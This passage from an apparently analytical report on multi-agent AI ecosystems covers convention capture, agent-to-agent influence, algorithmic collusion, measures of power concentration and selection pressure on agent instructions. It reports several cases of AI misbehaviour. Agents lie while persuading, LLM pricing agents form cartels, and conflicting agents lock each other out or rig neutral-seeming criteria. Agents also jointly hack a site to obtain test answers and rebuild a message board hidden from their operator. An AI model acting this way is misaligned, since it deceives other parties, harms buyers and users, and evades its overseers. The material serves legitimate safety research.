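| QwQ-32B | Stronger word | 43.5% | 42.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Weaker word | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Stronger word | 23.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | Weaker word | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A likely reason is that committed agents cluster by chance. If 13% of agents are committed and everyone has four fixed contacts, about one agent in twelve has at least two committed contacts. Such an agent hears the new word in at least half of its interactions, may switch to it, and then influences its own neighbours. But Llama's stronger words were harder to overturn on the sparse network, so an assessor can't simply adjust results from fully connected tests downward.

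The structure of the network occasionally changed which convention the agents adopted. When 1,000 GPT-4o agents could all meet, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs. When each agent had four contacts, "he" won in 71% of runs with 1,000 agents and in every run with 100,000.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and every population contained copies of a single model. The agents always chose between two words. With more options, an attacker could take an indirect route, such as moving the population to a third word first.

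### From names to opinions and prices

Players lose nothing by changing a name, and neither player prefers one name to another. But a convention of refusing returns benefits sellers at buyers' expense. There is little evidence that the two kinds of convention behave alike.

The closest evidence comes from De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as pro-immigration and anti-immigration. One agent at a time saw which position every other agent supported and then chose its own. Let $m$ be the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports the second position to 1 when everyone supports the first. The chance that an agent chose the first position closely followed

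$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\bigr)$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ the model's own preference for the first position. Suppose $\beta$ is 2. If $h$ is 0.2, an agent chooses the first position 69% of the time when opinion is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when everyone else supports the second. A population that starts out united behind the second position then stays there for a very long time. If $h$ is 0.4, these figures are 83% and 8%, and the population drifts back to the position it prefers. At this level of conformity, the boundary lies at about 0.27.

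More than 60% of the pairs were on the vulnerable side of the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In some cases, a committed group less than a tenth the size of a population of 50 agents tipped it. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the population reversed its position on gender self-identification and did not change back after the committed agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 committed agents had no lasting effect.

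The agents in this experiment saw only labels, had no memory and exchanged no reasons, so the results may reflect imitation more than values. It is also unclear whether newer models would be easier to capture. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models followed the majority more closely, but in the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, the more capable models herded less.

Prices also differ from names in that sellers can punish those who deviate. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) cites simulated pricing programs that responded to undercutting with temporary price wars. A group of sellers committed to a low price might therefore provoke retaliation instead of getting others to adopt that price. The programs also settled on different prices in different runs. Anagnou and Salge treat such variation as a defining feature of a norm. Large populations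 in the naming game often lack it because they end on the same word in every run. None of these studies measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a price.

Even in naming games, the evidence on minorities is less secure than the evidence that conventions form. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 models through five games, including a naming game with committed minorities, and varied details that should not matter. Bin Tareaf judged only the formation of conventions to be robust. Part of the agreement came from agents seeing the names in the same order. When each agent saw the names in its own order, seven of eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list for every choice.

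### Argument, lies and threats

A committed agent in the naming game can only repeat itself, but real agents can also argue, lie and threaten. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these tactics work between two agents. In three of its five settings, one agent asks another to approve something that the rules give grounds to reject: a plan for handling personal data, a piece of code with a security flaw, or a report that departs from its research plan. In a fourth, two agents arrange a meeting for their users. The experimenters told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the other, and compared the results with runs without that instruction.

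| Instruction | Change in approvals (percentage points) | Won its preferred meeting time | No meeting agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | +18.9 | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | +31.2 | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | +5.7 | 53.5% | 44.7% |

When the first agent was not told to exert influence, it got its preferred time in only 2.7% of runs. Persuasion and coercion often backfired because the first agent turned down a compromise and no meeting took place, though the coercive negotiations also had fewer turns to reach a deal. Persistence probably explains some of the rise in approvals, since an agent told to exert influence could keep trying after a refusal, while the comparison runs ended with the first decision.

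The agents didn't keep to their assigned methods. Those told to persuade were forbidden to make things up, but 57% of their conversations about approvals contained a false claim. Leaving out these conversations and others that broke the rules hardly changed the average effect of persuasion, so honest argument can also win approvals that should be refused.

The reviewers were much better at resisting threats than lies. When they refused after a threat, they mentioned the threat 80% of the time and usually added that it had no bearing on the case. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. False claims often succeeded, as did claims that the reviewer couldn't check. In the code reviews, for example, some authors claimed that only certain traffic would reach the program, which they had no way of knowing, and the reviewers repeated this as fact. An agent that resists open pressure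 may therefore still be easy to deceive.

In the fifth setting, two agents did research side by side and shared a forum. When one agent had a hidden aim of diverting the other, the share of runs in which the second agent changed direction rose by 21 percentage points. When both agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose by more than 62 points.

Smith and colleagues tested only pairs of agents, so their results do not show how far influence travels through a population. But an attacker who can get a well-connected agent to believe a false claim may not need to control that agent, because it will pass the claim on in good faith. Microsoft observed that, in networks of agents, an attacker could use a trusted agent's reputation to introduce a false claim, which other agents then supported with convincing but fabricated evidence.

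### Why more suspicion is not enough

One might respond by making agents more suspicious. Two experiments by Anthropic show why this is risky.

In one test, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, and must rely on reports from four scouts, one of which lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warns the agent, but the reports overlap, so it can identify the liar by noticing which scout the others contradict. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

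In the other experiment, four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. Suppose all four know the same three points in favour of Anna, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent knows three points for Anna and one for Ben, so it prefers Anna, although together they know four points for Ben. The group chooses correctly only if its members mention what they alone know and the others take it seriously. Mythos 5 groups chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups running on the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Single agents with all the facts came close to 100%.

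*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also reports consistent failures of this kind and offers 65 such problems as a benchmark. According to *Consilience* (2026), adding agents or rounds of discussion does not guarantee better results, and groups of people also spend more time on facts they share than on facts that only one of them knows.

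In the first experiment, the scout that contradicts the others is lying, but in the second, the lone dissenter may hold the decisive fact. Suppose an agent believes a lone dissenter a fraction $t$ of the time, whether or not the dissenter is lying. It is right $1-t$ of the time when the dissenter is lying and $t$ of the time when the dissenter is telling the truth. If both situations are equally common, the agent is right half the time at any value of $t$, because greater suspicion makes it reject true reports as well as lies.

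An agent can do better only if it can tell the two situations apart. Mythos 5 had the best results in both experiments, so more capable models may partly manage this on their own. People also rely on institutions for this. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness. It also notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose. A reputation system would let agents judge a dissenter by its record, but it would also give attackers a new target. Microsoft found that an attacker could take over the way agents check each other's claims, so that the checks reinforced falsehoods.

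## Concentration of control and how to measure it

The company that runs a reputation system has power over every agent that relies on it, the same power an attacker would gain by taking over the system. If the company can lower any seller's score without giving a reason, sellers need to stay on good terms with it, even if it has treated them fairly so far.

### Power that nobody uses

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one party interferes with another's choice when it removes an option, replaces it with a worse one, misrepresents it, or credibly threatens to do any of these. A marketplace operator interferes with a seller if it deletes a listing, adds a penalty for selling elsewhere, or gives false figures about demand. It dominates the seller if it could do such things at will, or nearly so. Pettit's example is an employer who lets an employee speak about politics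 at election time but could fire them for it, so the employee can speak only with the employer's permission.

Most people are subject to some power of this kind, so Pettit adds a threshold. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices that matter for a good life in a given society, such as making contracts or moving house. People have enough protection if they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This protection need not be complete, because some penalties are trivial and social norms restrain some powerful people.

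Counting abuses is not enough to assess an ecosystem. Suppose one marketplace expelled 50 sellers last year, gave each a reason, and let them appeal to an independent panel, which reinstated eight. Another marketplace expelled nobody, but its terms allow it to expel anyone at any time. The second has the cleaner record, but its sellers have more reason to keep quiet about high fees. Sellers who fear expulsion avoid provoking the operator, so it has less need to expel them.

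An assessor should also list who can expel an agent, change its ranking, freeze its money or alter the model it runs on. For each power, the list should show who can block or reverse its use, how easily the affected party could leave, and what it would lose by leaving. A seller who can move to an equally good marketplace in an afternoon has little to fear from expulsion.

### Objections to Pettit's account

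The most common objection is that the definition covers too much. Strong people could overpower weak ones, and carers could harm the people they look after, but it seems wrong to say that all of them dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes two responses. Some philosophers count only actual or attempted interference, so they would find no domination in the second marketplace. Others count power itself, but only the power to do things without risking a serious penalty. The second response suits assessment better, provided the assessor checks whether anyone enforces the penalties.

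Another objection is that a dominator's habits matter. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but is known to attack only Black children. If power alone counts, he dominates all the smaller children equally, but the Black children have more to fear. Records of abuse are therefore still useful for showing who is most at risk.

Frank Lovett argues that a group has the power to dominate someone only if its members have solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. Without this condition, everyone might seem to be dominated all the time, since enough people could always gang up on any individual. Students could together drive a professor out of a classroom, but they lack this power because a student who charged the lectern could not expect the others to follow. Diners in an expensive restaurant do have it over a homeless man, since they can expect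 each other and the staff to help remove him. Agents that run on the same model may be closer to the diners, because they often act alike without any discussion.

Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that the capacity to interfere is too broad a test of domination, and that social standing also matters. Someone who has escaped from slavery might rob a slaveholder at gunpoint, but law and custom still support the slaveholder. By this standard, a hacker who hijacks a seller's agent for an hour has only a temporary opportunity to interfere, while an operator whose terms authorise expulsion holds a position of power. An assessor should look for both, but the hacker calls for better security and the operator for limits on its authority.

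Niko Kolodny objects that domination is only one part of a wider wrong, which he calls subordination. People can also rank below others because they have less influence over third parties or because others give them less regard. A small seller might be safe from expulsion and still have no say in the marketplace's rules. Pettit defends domination as the better guide to what a state should prevent. But measures of concentration mostly compare the power of different parties, which is closer to Kolodny's concern.

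### Who holds the power

Power over an ecosystem can belong to very different parties, and an inspection of individual agents would reveal only some of them.

| Who holds it | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A payment agent that can freeze any seller's money | The agent's permissions |
| A coalition of agents | Sellers' agents that all cut prices when one of them undercuts the rest | How the agents respond to each other |
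| A model supplier | A company that can change or withdraw the model behind most buyers' agents | Contracts and control of updates |
| A platform | An operator that ranks listings, sets fees and expels sellers | Terms of service and appeals |
| A person with many agents | A trader behind 60 seemingly separate accounts | Ownership and payment records |

Theorists disagree about whether an AI agent can itself dominate anyone. Pettit requires the dominator to know about its power, and most republican theorists think that only a being capable of intentional action can dominate. Others think that systems and norms can too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions warehouses where software assigns work and cuts the hours of slow workers, who typically have no way to contest it. An assessor needs to know whether a person can overrule the software, but does not need to settle the wider question.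 If the payment agent freezes accounts on its owner's orders, the owner holds the power, but replacing the owner will not help if nobody can overrule the agent.

People can also lose control without anyone gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. When Anthropic's agents flooded the job queue, their users lost control in this sense, but no agent controlled the queue. A drop in what people can achieve is a reason to look for a dominator, but there may not be one.

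### Four routes to control

A party can gain control by accumulating resources. Suppose two traders start with equal capital, and one's agent earns 10% a month while the other's earns 5%. If both reinvest everything, the first trader holds 75% of their combined capital after two years. Neither has broken a rule, and a monthly check would show only small changes in their shares.

Excluding rivals is faster. A large seller could persuade the operator to require an expensive security certificate, or it could buy up all the delivery slots for a weekend. The excluded sellers then lose customers and reputation, which makes it harder for them to return.

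Ownership of shared infrastructure can bring control without a large share of trade. A company that verifies agents' identities can stop others from selling goods even if it sells none itself. Control of a hub has a similar effect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, warn that populations of agents might themselves capture shared infrastructure. They distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations govern under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that governs a system alone can correct a capture itself, but in an open environment it may be unclear who could do so.

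The fourth route is collusion, which gives a group power that no member has alone. Experimenters have studied it more closely than the other three routes.

### How pricing programs learn to collude

A seller that breaks with a cartel can gain a lot in the short run. In one simulated market with four sellers, each earns 0.20 per round if all charge the price a monopolist would choose, and 0.08 if they compete. A seller that undercuts the others earns 0.34 in the first round, before they respond. If the others then compete for one round before raising their prices again, the seller earns 0.42 over the two rounds, slightly more than the 0.40 it would have earned by keeping its price high. If they compete for two rounds, it earns 0.50 over three rounds instead of 0.60, so a short punishment is enough to keep the cartel together.

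*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn this by trial and error. Each program chose among 15 prices and had a record of only the previous round's prices. For every combination of those prices, it kept an estimate of how much each new price would earn in the long run, and updated one estimate after each round. The programs could not communicate and started with no information about the market.

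To measure collusion, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit $\bar\pi$ with the competitive profit $\pi^N$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^M$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N}$$

A value of 0 means that sellers earn no more than under competition, and 1 means that they earn as much as a monopolist would. More competitors reduced collusion but did not end it. The programs reached 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

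High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly designed program might fail to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs without memory, which could not punish each other, set nearly competitive prices.

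Nobody carries out such a threat as long as it works, so an assessor who only watched the market would see steady, high prices and no price wars. The experimenters detected the threat only because they provoked it, and assessors may need to test for other unused powers in the same way.

In one typical set-up, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. They began to raise prices much earlier, but the slow learning made the danger look remote.

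#### Language models need no such training

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit, saw past prices and wrote notes for its next decision. Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and nobody told them that their competitor was a program. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

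The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version included a reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales, while another repeated that profit was important. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the second led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, agents given the second version answered that lower prices bring more sales, so they did not lack that information.

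To find out why the agents kept prices high, the researchers went back to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The agents' stated fear of a price war was therefore one cause of the high prices.

The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Fish and colleagues point out that every merchant in such a market may have acted in good faith. If a merchant had asked GPT-4 whether it would collude, the answer would have been no.

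Agents that can talk to each other make their agreements explicit. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents had the same costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without one matched each other's prices to the penny through public listings. Anthropic counts both as collusion. The second case is less clear, because sellers of identical goods also match prices when they compete, and Anthropic gives no profit figures. Models from every major developer also used an optional chat channel to form cartels in the simulated auctions of *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*.

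#### Mixed markets

Real sellers use models from different companies, which might make it harder to settle on a common price. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in the four-seller market from the example above, using the cheapest models from four companies, set to reason as little as possible. When all four sellers used the same model, Claude agents captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini agents 72% and DeepSeek agents 24%. GPT agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge.

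Mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from its partners' behaviour, and markets that included Claude were less so. Only the market with one seller of each kind was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

Among the three models that colluded, Gemini was the seller that raised prices, but it earned the least in mixed markets, and DeepSeek earned the most. Gemini opened with the highest prices, and the others charged a few cents less and took many of its customers. A regulator who assumed that the most profitable seller led the cartel would therefore pick the wrong one.

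These are all simulations, but the rise in margins at German petrol stations is consistent with their results. Lee notes that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had.

### When agents can shut each other out

One party can dominate another without being stronger. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt describes two equally good gunslingers, each of whom could kill the other at any moment. Three agents were in a similar position when Anthropic gave them incompatible instructions for the same program, since each could shut out the others.

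Anthropic sorted each model's 120 runs into four groups: force, if one agent locked the others out; passivity, if all but one gave up; truce, if all agreed to a solution; and unsettled, if none of these had happened after four hours. In some Mythos 5 runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first won by force and then given back control. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not always better at settling conflicts, and that they can use force sooner.

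A truce between agents can still be bad for the people they work for. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to compare how well their versions of the program performed. The losers then accepted the winner's version and gave up their own users' instructions. In one case, the eventual winner had considered which criteria would look neutral but favour its version. An assessor who counted only peaceful settlements would record a success, even though two of the three users had lost control of their project without being consulted.

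### Three measures of concentration

Suppose four companies, A, B, C and D, run all the sellers' agents on the bicycle marketplace. They account for 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales, and they vote on the marketplace's rules in proportion to these shares.

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage shares $s_i$:

$$H=\sum_i s_i^2 = 40^2+30^2+20^2+10^2 = 3{,}000$$

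The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one company has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the effective number of companies, here 3.3, which means the market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 companies of equal size. Squaring the shares gives large companies more weight, so the index rises when a large company takes over a small one's customers.

Another measure is the smallest number of parties that together hold more than half. Here it is two, since A and B together hold 70%. This measure shows how few parties would have to collude to control a vote, which the Herfindahl index does not. But it is crude, because it is also two when the shares are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%.

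The Banzhaf index measures how often each party's vote is decisive. To calculate it, one lists every coalition with more than half the votes and identifies the members whose departure would end its majority.

| Majority coalition | Share of votes | Members it cannot lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70% | A, B |
| A, C | 60% | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90% | A |
| A, B, D | 80% | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70% | A, C |
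| B, C, D | 60% | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | none |

A appears five times in the last column, B and C three times each, and D once. Their shares of voting power are therefore 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than C but no more power, because C's votes would work just as well in any majority that needs B's.

Small changes in shares or rules can shift voting power a lot. If three companies have 49%, 49% and 2%, any two form a majority, so all three have equal power. A company with 51% has all the power, even though the Herfindahl index would be almost the same if it had 49%. If the four companies on the marketplace needed two thirds of the votes to change a rule, no change could pass without A, and A's share of voting power would rise from 5/12 to 1/2.

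The Banzhaf index treats all coalitions as equally likely, which is wrong if B and C are bitter rivals. It also applies only where parties decide by something like a vote, so it can't measure control over market prices.

#### What the measures miss

All three measures assume that the parties are independent. If A and C secretly have the same owner, the picture changes completely:

| | Four separate owners | Same owner for A and C |
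|---|---|---|
| Herfindahl index | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Effective number | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Parties needed for a majority | 2 | 1 |
| Voting power | 5/12, 3/12, 3/12, 1/12 | all with the common owner |

The same mistake can occur with accounts. If 100 agents each make 1% of sales, the effective number is 100. If one person controls 60 of them, the effective number is 2.7, and that person has a majority of sales. Partial ownership is harder to handle, because an investor who owns a fifth of every company may influence them all without controlling any.

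The Herfindahl index also does not detect collusion. Lee's markets all had four sellers, so with equal shares the index would be 2,500 in each, whether the sellers captured 79% of the gain from collusion or none. The three agents in Anthropic's conflict experiment started as equals, with an effective number of 3, but in some runs one of them soon had sole control.

The result depends on what the assessor counts as the market. If small shops sell as many bicycles offline as the four companies sell online, counting the shops too halves each company's share and lowers the index from 3,000 to about 750. The lower figure is right only for buyers who can easily visit a shop.

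It also depends on what the shares measure. The four companies might all use one model supplier and one payment service, which would give an index of 10,000 for both. An assessor should therefore calculate concentration separately for sales, models, computing power, payments and identity checks. The operator that can expel all four companies has no share of sales, so even then its power would appear only in the list of who can do what to whom.

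### Is concentration always bad?

A large actor can have good reasons to keep an ecosystem safe. Suppose a company gains 1 by flooding a shared job queue, and the queue's users lose a total of 3, split in proportion to their use. A company with 40% of the use would lose 1.2, so it is better off holding back. One with 30% would lose only 0.9, so it floods the queue, and smaller companies have even less reason for restraint. A company with all the use would bear the full loss.

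A large actor can also stop others from causing harm. The operator of the only marketplace can block a fraudulent agent everywhere at once, while ten operators would first have to warn each other and agree that the agent was a fraud. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that an organisation that governs every agent can act on the whole system, and that this ability shrinks as more organisations become involved.

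But a large actor guards against the harms that it bears itself, and the company with 40% of the job queue has no similar reason to worry about fumes in a street where none of its staff live. A large actor can also present the exclusion of a rival as a safety measure, and outsiders may lack the information to tell whether it is one. Its mistakes also reach more people, as Kohli's simulation of false news at a dominant AI provider showed.

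Republican theorists do not regard all large powers as dominating. They rely on a strong legal system to protect people from each other, and then ask what restrains the state. The same question applies to an operator that enforces safety rules, whether one authority or several restrain it. Lovett argued in his earlier work that public, reliably enforced rules are enough to prevent domination, even if they favour the powerful. An operator that published its grounds for expulsion and accepted an independent panel's rulings would pass this test.

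Pettit also requires that the people under a power share in controlling it. An uncomfortable implication of Lovett's view supports this requirement. Lovett accepted that even racial segregation in the American South might have stopped being domination, though it would still have been oppression, if officials had strictly followed its written rules. An operator could likewise strictly apply a published rule to sellers who had no part in making it and no way to change it.

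## Survival of these properties under competition

An operator that gives sellers a vote and a right to appeal bears costs that a harsher rival avoids. If the rival can charge lower fees and attracts more trade as a result, these protections may disappear even though nobody decided to end them. Restrained agents face the same problem when less restrained ones earn more.

Selection needs only variation, unequal success and copying, so it can act on agents that don't reproduce themselves or try to spread. On the bicycle marketplace, sellers might give their agents different instructions, and other sellers might then copy the instructions that earn more.

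In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and return with a catch. Suppose other captains copy the more profitable boats, so that the ratio of reckless to cautious boats grows by 10% each season. After about 23 seasons the fleet is evenly split, and after about 46 seasons 90 of the 100 boats ignore warnings. If the ratio starts at $r_0$ and grows by a fraction $a$ each round, it is $r_0(1+a)^n$ after $n$ rounds. Halving $a$ roughly doubles the time this shift takes but doesn't prevent it. A fine large enough to make recklessness less profitable than caution would reverse the trend.

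### What buyers pay for

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) ran this process with 20 agents over 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each round they did the same calculation with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units of money for any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 for each token (a unit of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a model made a replacement by rewriting the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model was given the payment rules.

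In both markets, 37% of answers were right at first. Accuracy rose to 94% in the market with fines and fell to 10% in the market that charged for text, where instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" spread. Accuracy fell because a model that writes less also calculates less carefully, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. The rewriting alone did not cause the fall, since accuracy ended at 67% in a comparison group where agents disappeared and multiplied at random.

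Selection also reduced variety. In eight of the ten runs with a charge for text, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the comparison group. The danger is greater for services that are hard to check, such as advice, because buyers who can check a calculation would soon stop paying for wrong answers.

### Machines that make more machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether market prices could keep AI useful to people. In their model, each firm runs a machine whose software divides its output between copies of the machine and goods for people. Each machine wears out after one period, so people get the most goods if every machine makes exactly one copy. A copying error then produces a machine that makes slightly more than one copy.

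If buyers understand the software perfectly, the price of such a machine can fall to zero. Firms would then lose money by giving it enough electricity to multiply, so it doesn't spread. If buyers cannot tell machines apart, such a machine gets as much electricity as the others and spreads.

Ely and Szentes were most interested in the case between these two, where buyers observe the number of copies with a random error of at most $a$. Any observation up to $1+a$ could come from a normal machine. Even if buyers scrap all copies from a machine that exceeds this limit, a machine that makes $h$ copies multiplies each period by at least

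$$h \times G(1+a-h)$$

where $G(x)$ is the chance that the error is no larger than $x$. Suppose errors range up to 0.1 in either direction and become steadily rarer towards that limit. Buyers catch a machine that makes 1.05 copies 12.5% of the time. It multiplies by 0.92 and dies out. But they catch a machine that makes 1.01 copies only 0.5% of the time, so it multiplies by 1.005 and slowly takes over. More precise observation makes the undetected excess smaller but never removes it. Ely and Szentes conclude that the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make nothing but machines and people get nothing.

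This result depends on errors near the limit being very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5% chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies. It would then multiply by only 0.96, so buyers could keep it out by scrapping every suspicious copy. The model also assumes that people cannot change the software.

### A farming economy run by agents

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) builds on this theory but gives people no control, to test whether agents could restrain one another. Its simulation has 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, each run by an agent based on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. Each agent has a constitution, a short list of rules in plain language.

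In each round, the agents choose seeds, and the experimenter pairs every barley farm with a hops farm. Each agent reads the other's constitution and decides whether to trade. If both agree, they make beer, and each agent splits its share between sending beer to people and investing in expansion. Forty farms then close. Existing farms gain new ones in proportion to their investment, and each new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that gained it. A farm that gives away half its beer therefore gains about half as many new farms as one that keeps everything.

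The constitutions also change. After each round, each farm has a 25% chance of the model rewriting one of its rules from scratch, using only that round's events. The model then revises the whole list, with instructions to preserve existing rules and add useful lessons, such as which seeds yield most. A constitution can hold at most ten rules.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions, with ten runs of 100 rounds each:

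- Altruists send at least half their beer to people.
- Enforcers also refuse partners that do not promise people at least 40%.
- Norm enforcers also refuse partners that are not selective about their own partners.
- Pragmatic norm enforcers relax these restrictions when the average share sent to people falls below 40%. They send only 30% themselves if their partner makes no commitment to people.

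| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Beer sent to people | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcers | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcers | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcers | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement helped, but the norm enforcers refused so many trades that production fell, so they sent people hardly more beer than the simple enforcers did. Sharing declined over time under all four constitutions. In the last 20 rounds, people received only about 6% of the beer from the first three groups. Runs with the much smaller model Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

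#### Why enforcement failed

Simple enforcement breaks down in two steps. As long as every farm sends beer to people, a farm that stops checking its partners loses nothing. Once enough farms have stopped checking, a farm that keeps all its beer can find partners and grow faster. Norm enforcers prevent the first step by refusing to trade with farms that don't check, and Chassang proves that they can keep out any sufficiently small group of deviants.

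Norm enforcers cannot keep out a large group of selfish farms. Suppose norm enforcers give away half their beer and trade only with each other, and a share $u$ of all farms is selfish. A norm enforcer finds a willing partner $1-u$ of the time and invests half its beer, so its growth is proportional to $(1-u)/2$. A selfish farm can trade only with other selfish farms, so its growth is proportional to $u$. These rates are equal when $u$ is one third, so selfish farms take over once they exceed a third of the population. Norm enforcers need more than two thirds to take over again. With repeated random changes, the population ends up selfish far more often than generous.

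Pragmatic norm enforcers do better because they give up less when they are outnumbered. Chassang proves that, in a simplified model with only pragmatic and selfish farms and very rare mutations, the population can consist entirely of pragmatic farms at least half the time. The simulation was less favourable to them, partly because there are many more ways to weaken a rule than to restore it.

Frequent rewriting probably also contributed to the decline. A 25% chance of rewriting one of ten slots gives each original rule about a 2.5% chance of being lost per round, so even without selection, a rule would have only about an 8% chance of surviving 100 rounds in any one line of descent. Chassang chose high rates of change to reduce computation and reports no comparison in which farms spread at random, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to selection. A company could also forbid its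 agents to change certain rules.

### Why ambitious groups might spread

Chassang notes that agents can also copy ideas from each other without copying themselves. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, argues that this favours groups with ambitious goals. An agent with a modest goal can often succeed alone, while one with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access, so it has more reason to recruit others. If agents in a group then pick up new goals, the more ambitious goals may spread further because they give agents more reason to influence others. Finally, when operators shut groups down, those that hide well or keep re-forming survive.

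The evidence for Anderson's argument is mixed. When OpenAI agents jointly hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they seem to have looked for others mainly when they were stuck. They also rebuilt their message board after OpenAI cleared it without noticing what it was. But the group kept to the unambitious goal of getting the answers to a test, and did not show the goal drift one would expect from Anderson's argument. Anderson calls the part about goal drift more speculative, though he expects all three effects to grow as agents become more capable.

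Persistence is also weak evidence of ambition, because a group can be very persistent about a modest goal such as getting test answers. Agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have attracted badly behaved agents more than it changed well-behaved ones.

### Why norms become hard to change

A norm can survive even when most of the people it affects would prefer another. The norm against asking for a right of return in the bicycle marketplace is an example. Suppose a purchase is worth £20 to a buyer, or £25 with this right. If 10% of sellers' agents turn away anyone who asks for it, asking is worth £22.50 on average, so buyers' agents ask. If 30% turn them away, asking is worth only £17.50, so buyers' agents stop. Sellers then see fewer requests from good customers, which reinforces their suspicion of anyone who asks. New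 agents whose instructions are copied from existing agents follow the norm from the start.

A single buyer's agent that goes back to asking loses deals without changing how sellers behave. Sellers would change only if a critical mass of buyers' agents kept asking. Similarly, in the farming economy, a lone altruist grows more slowly than the selfish farms around it, and a lone norm enforcer cannot trade at all.

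Norms can also outlive their purpose. Refusing trades was meant to protect generosity among Chassang's farms, but at the end of the runs the farms still refused many trades even though they sent people hardly any beer.

A platform could ban a harmful norm among its own agents. But Baronchelli expects that a few platforms will govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will have the power to settle disputes between platforms. Norms between platforms would then be the hardest to change.

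### When people choose which agents are copied

Boudry and Friederich object in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes vary in how closely they resemble natural selection, so arguments from biology do not automatically apply to AI. If people decide which systems to copy, the process is closer to animal domestication, and people can select for restraint.

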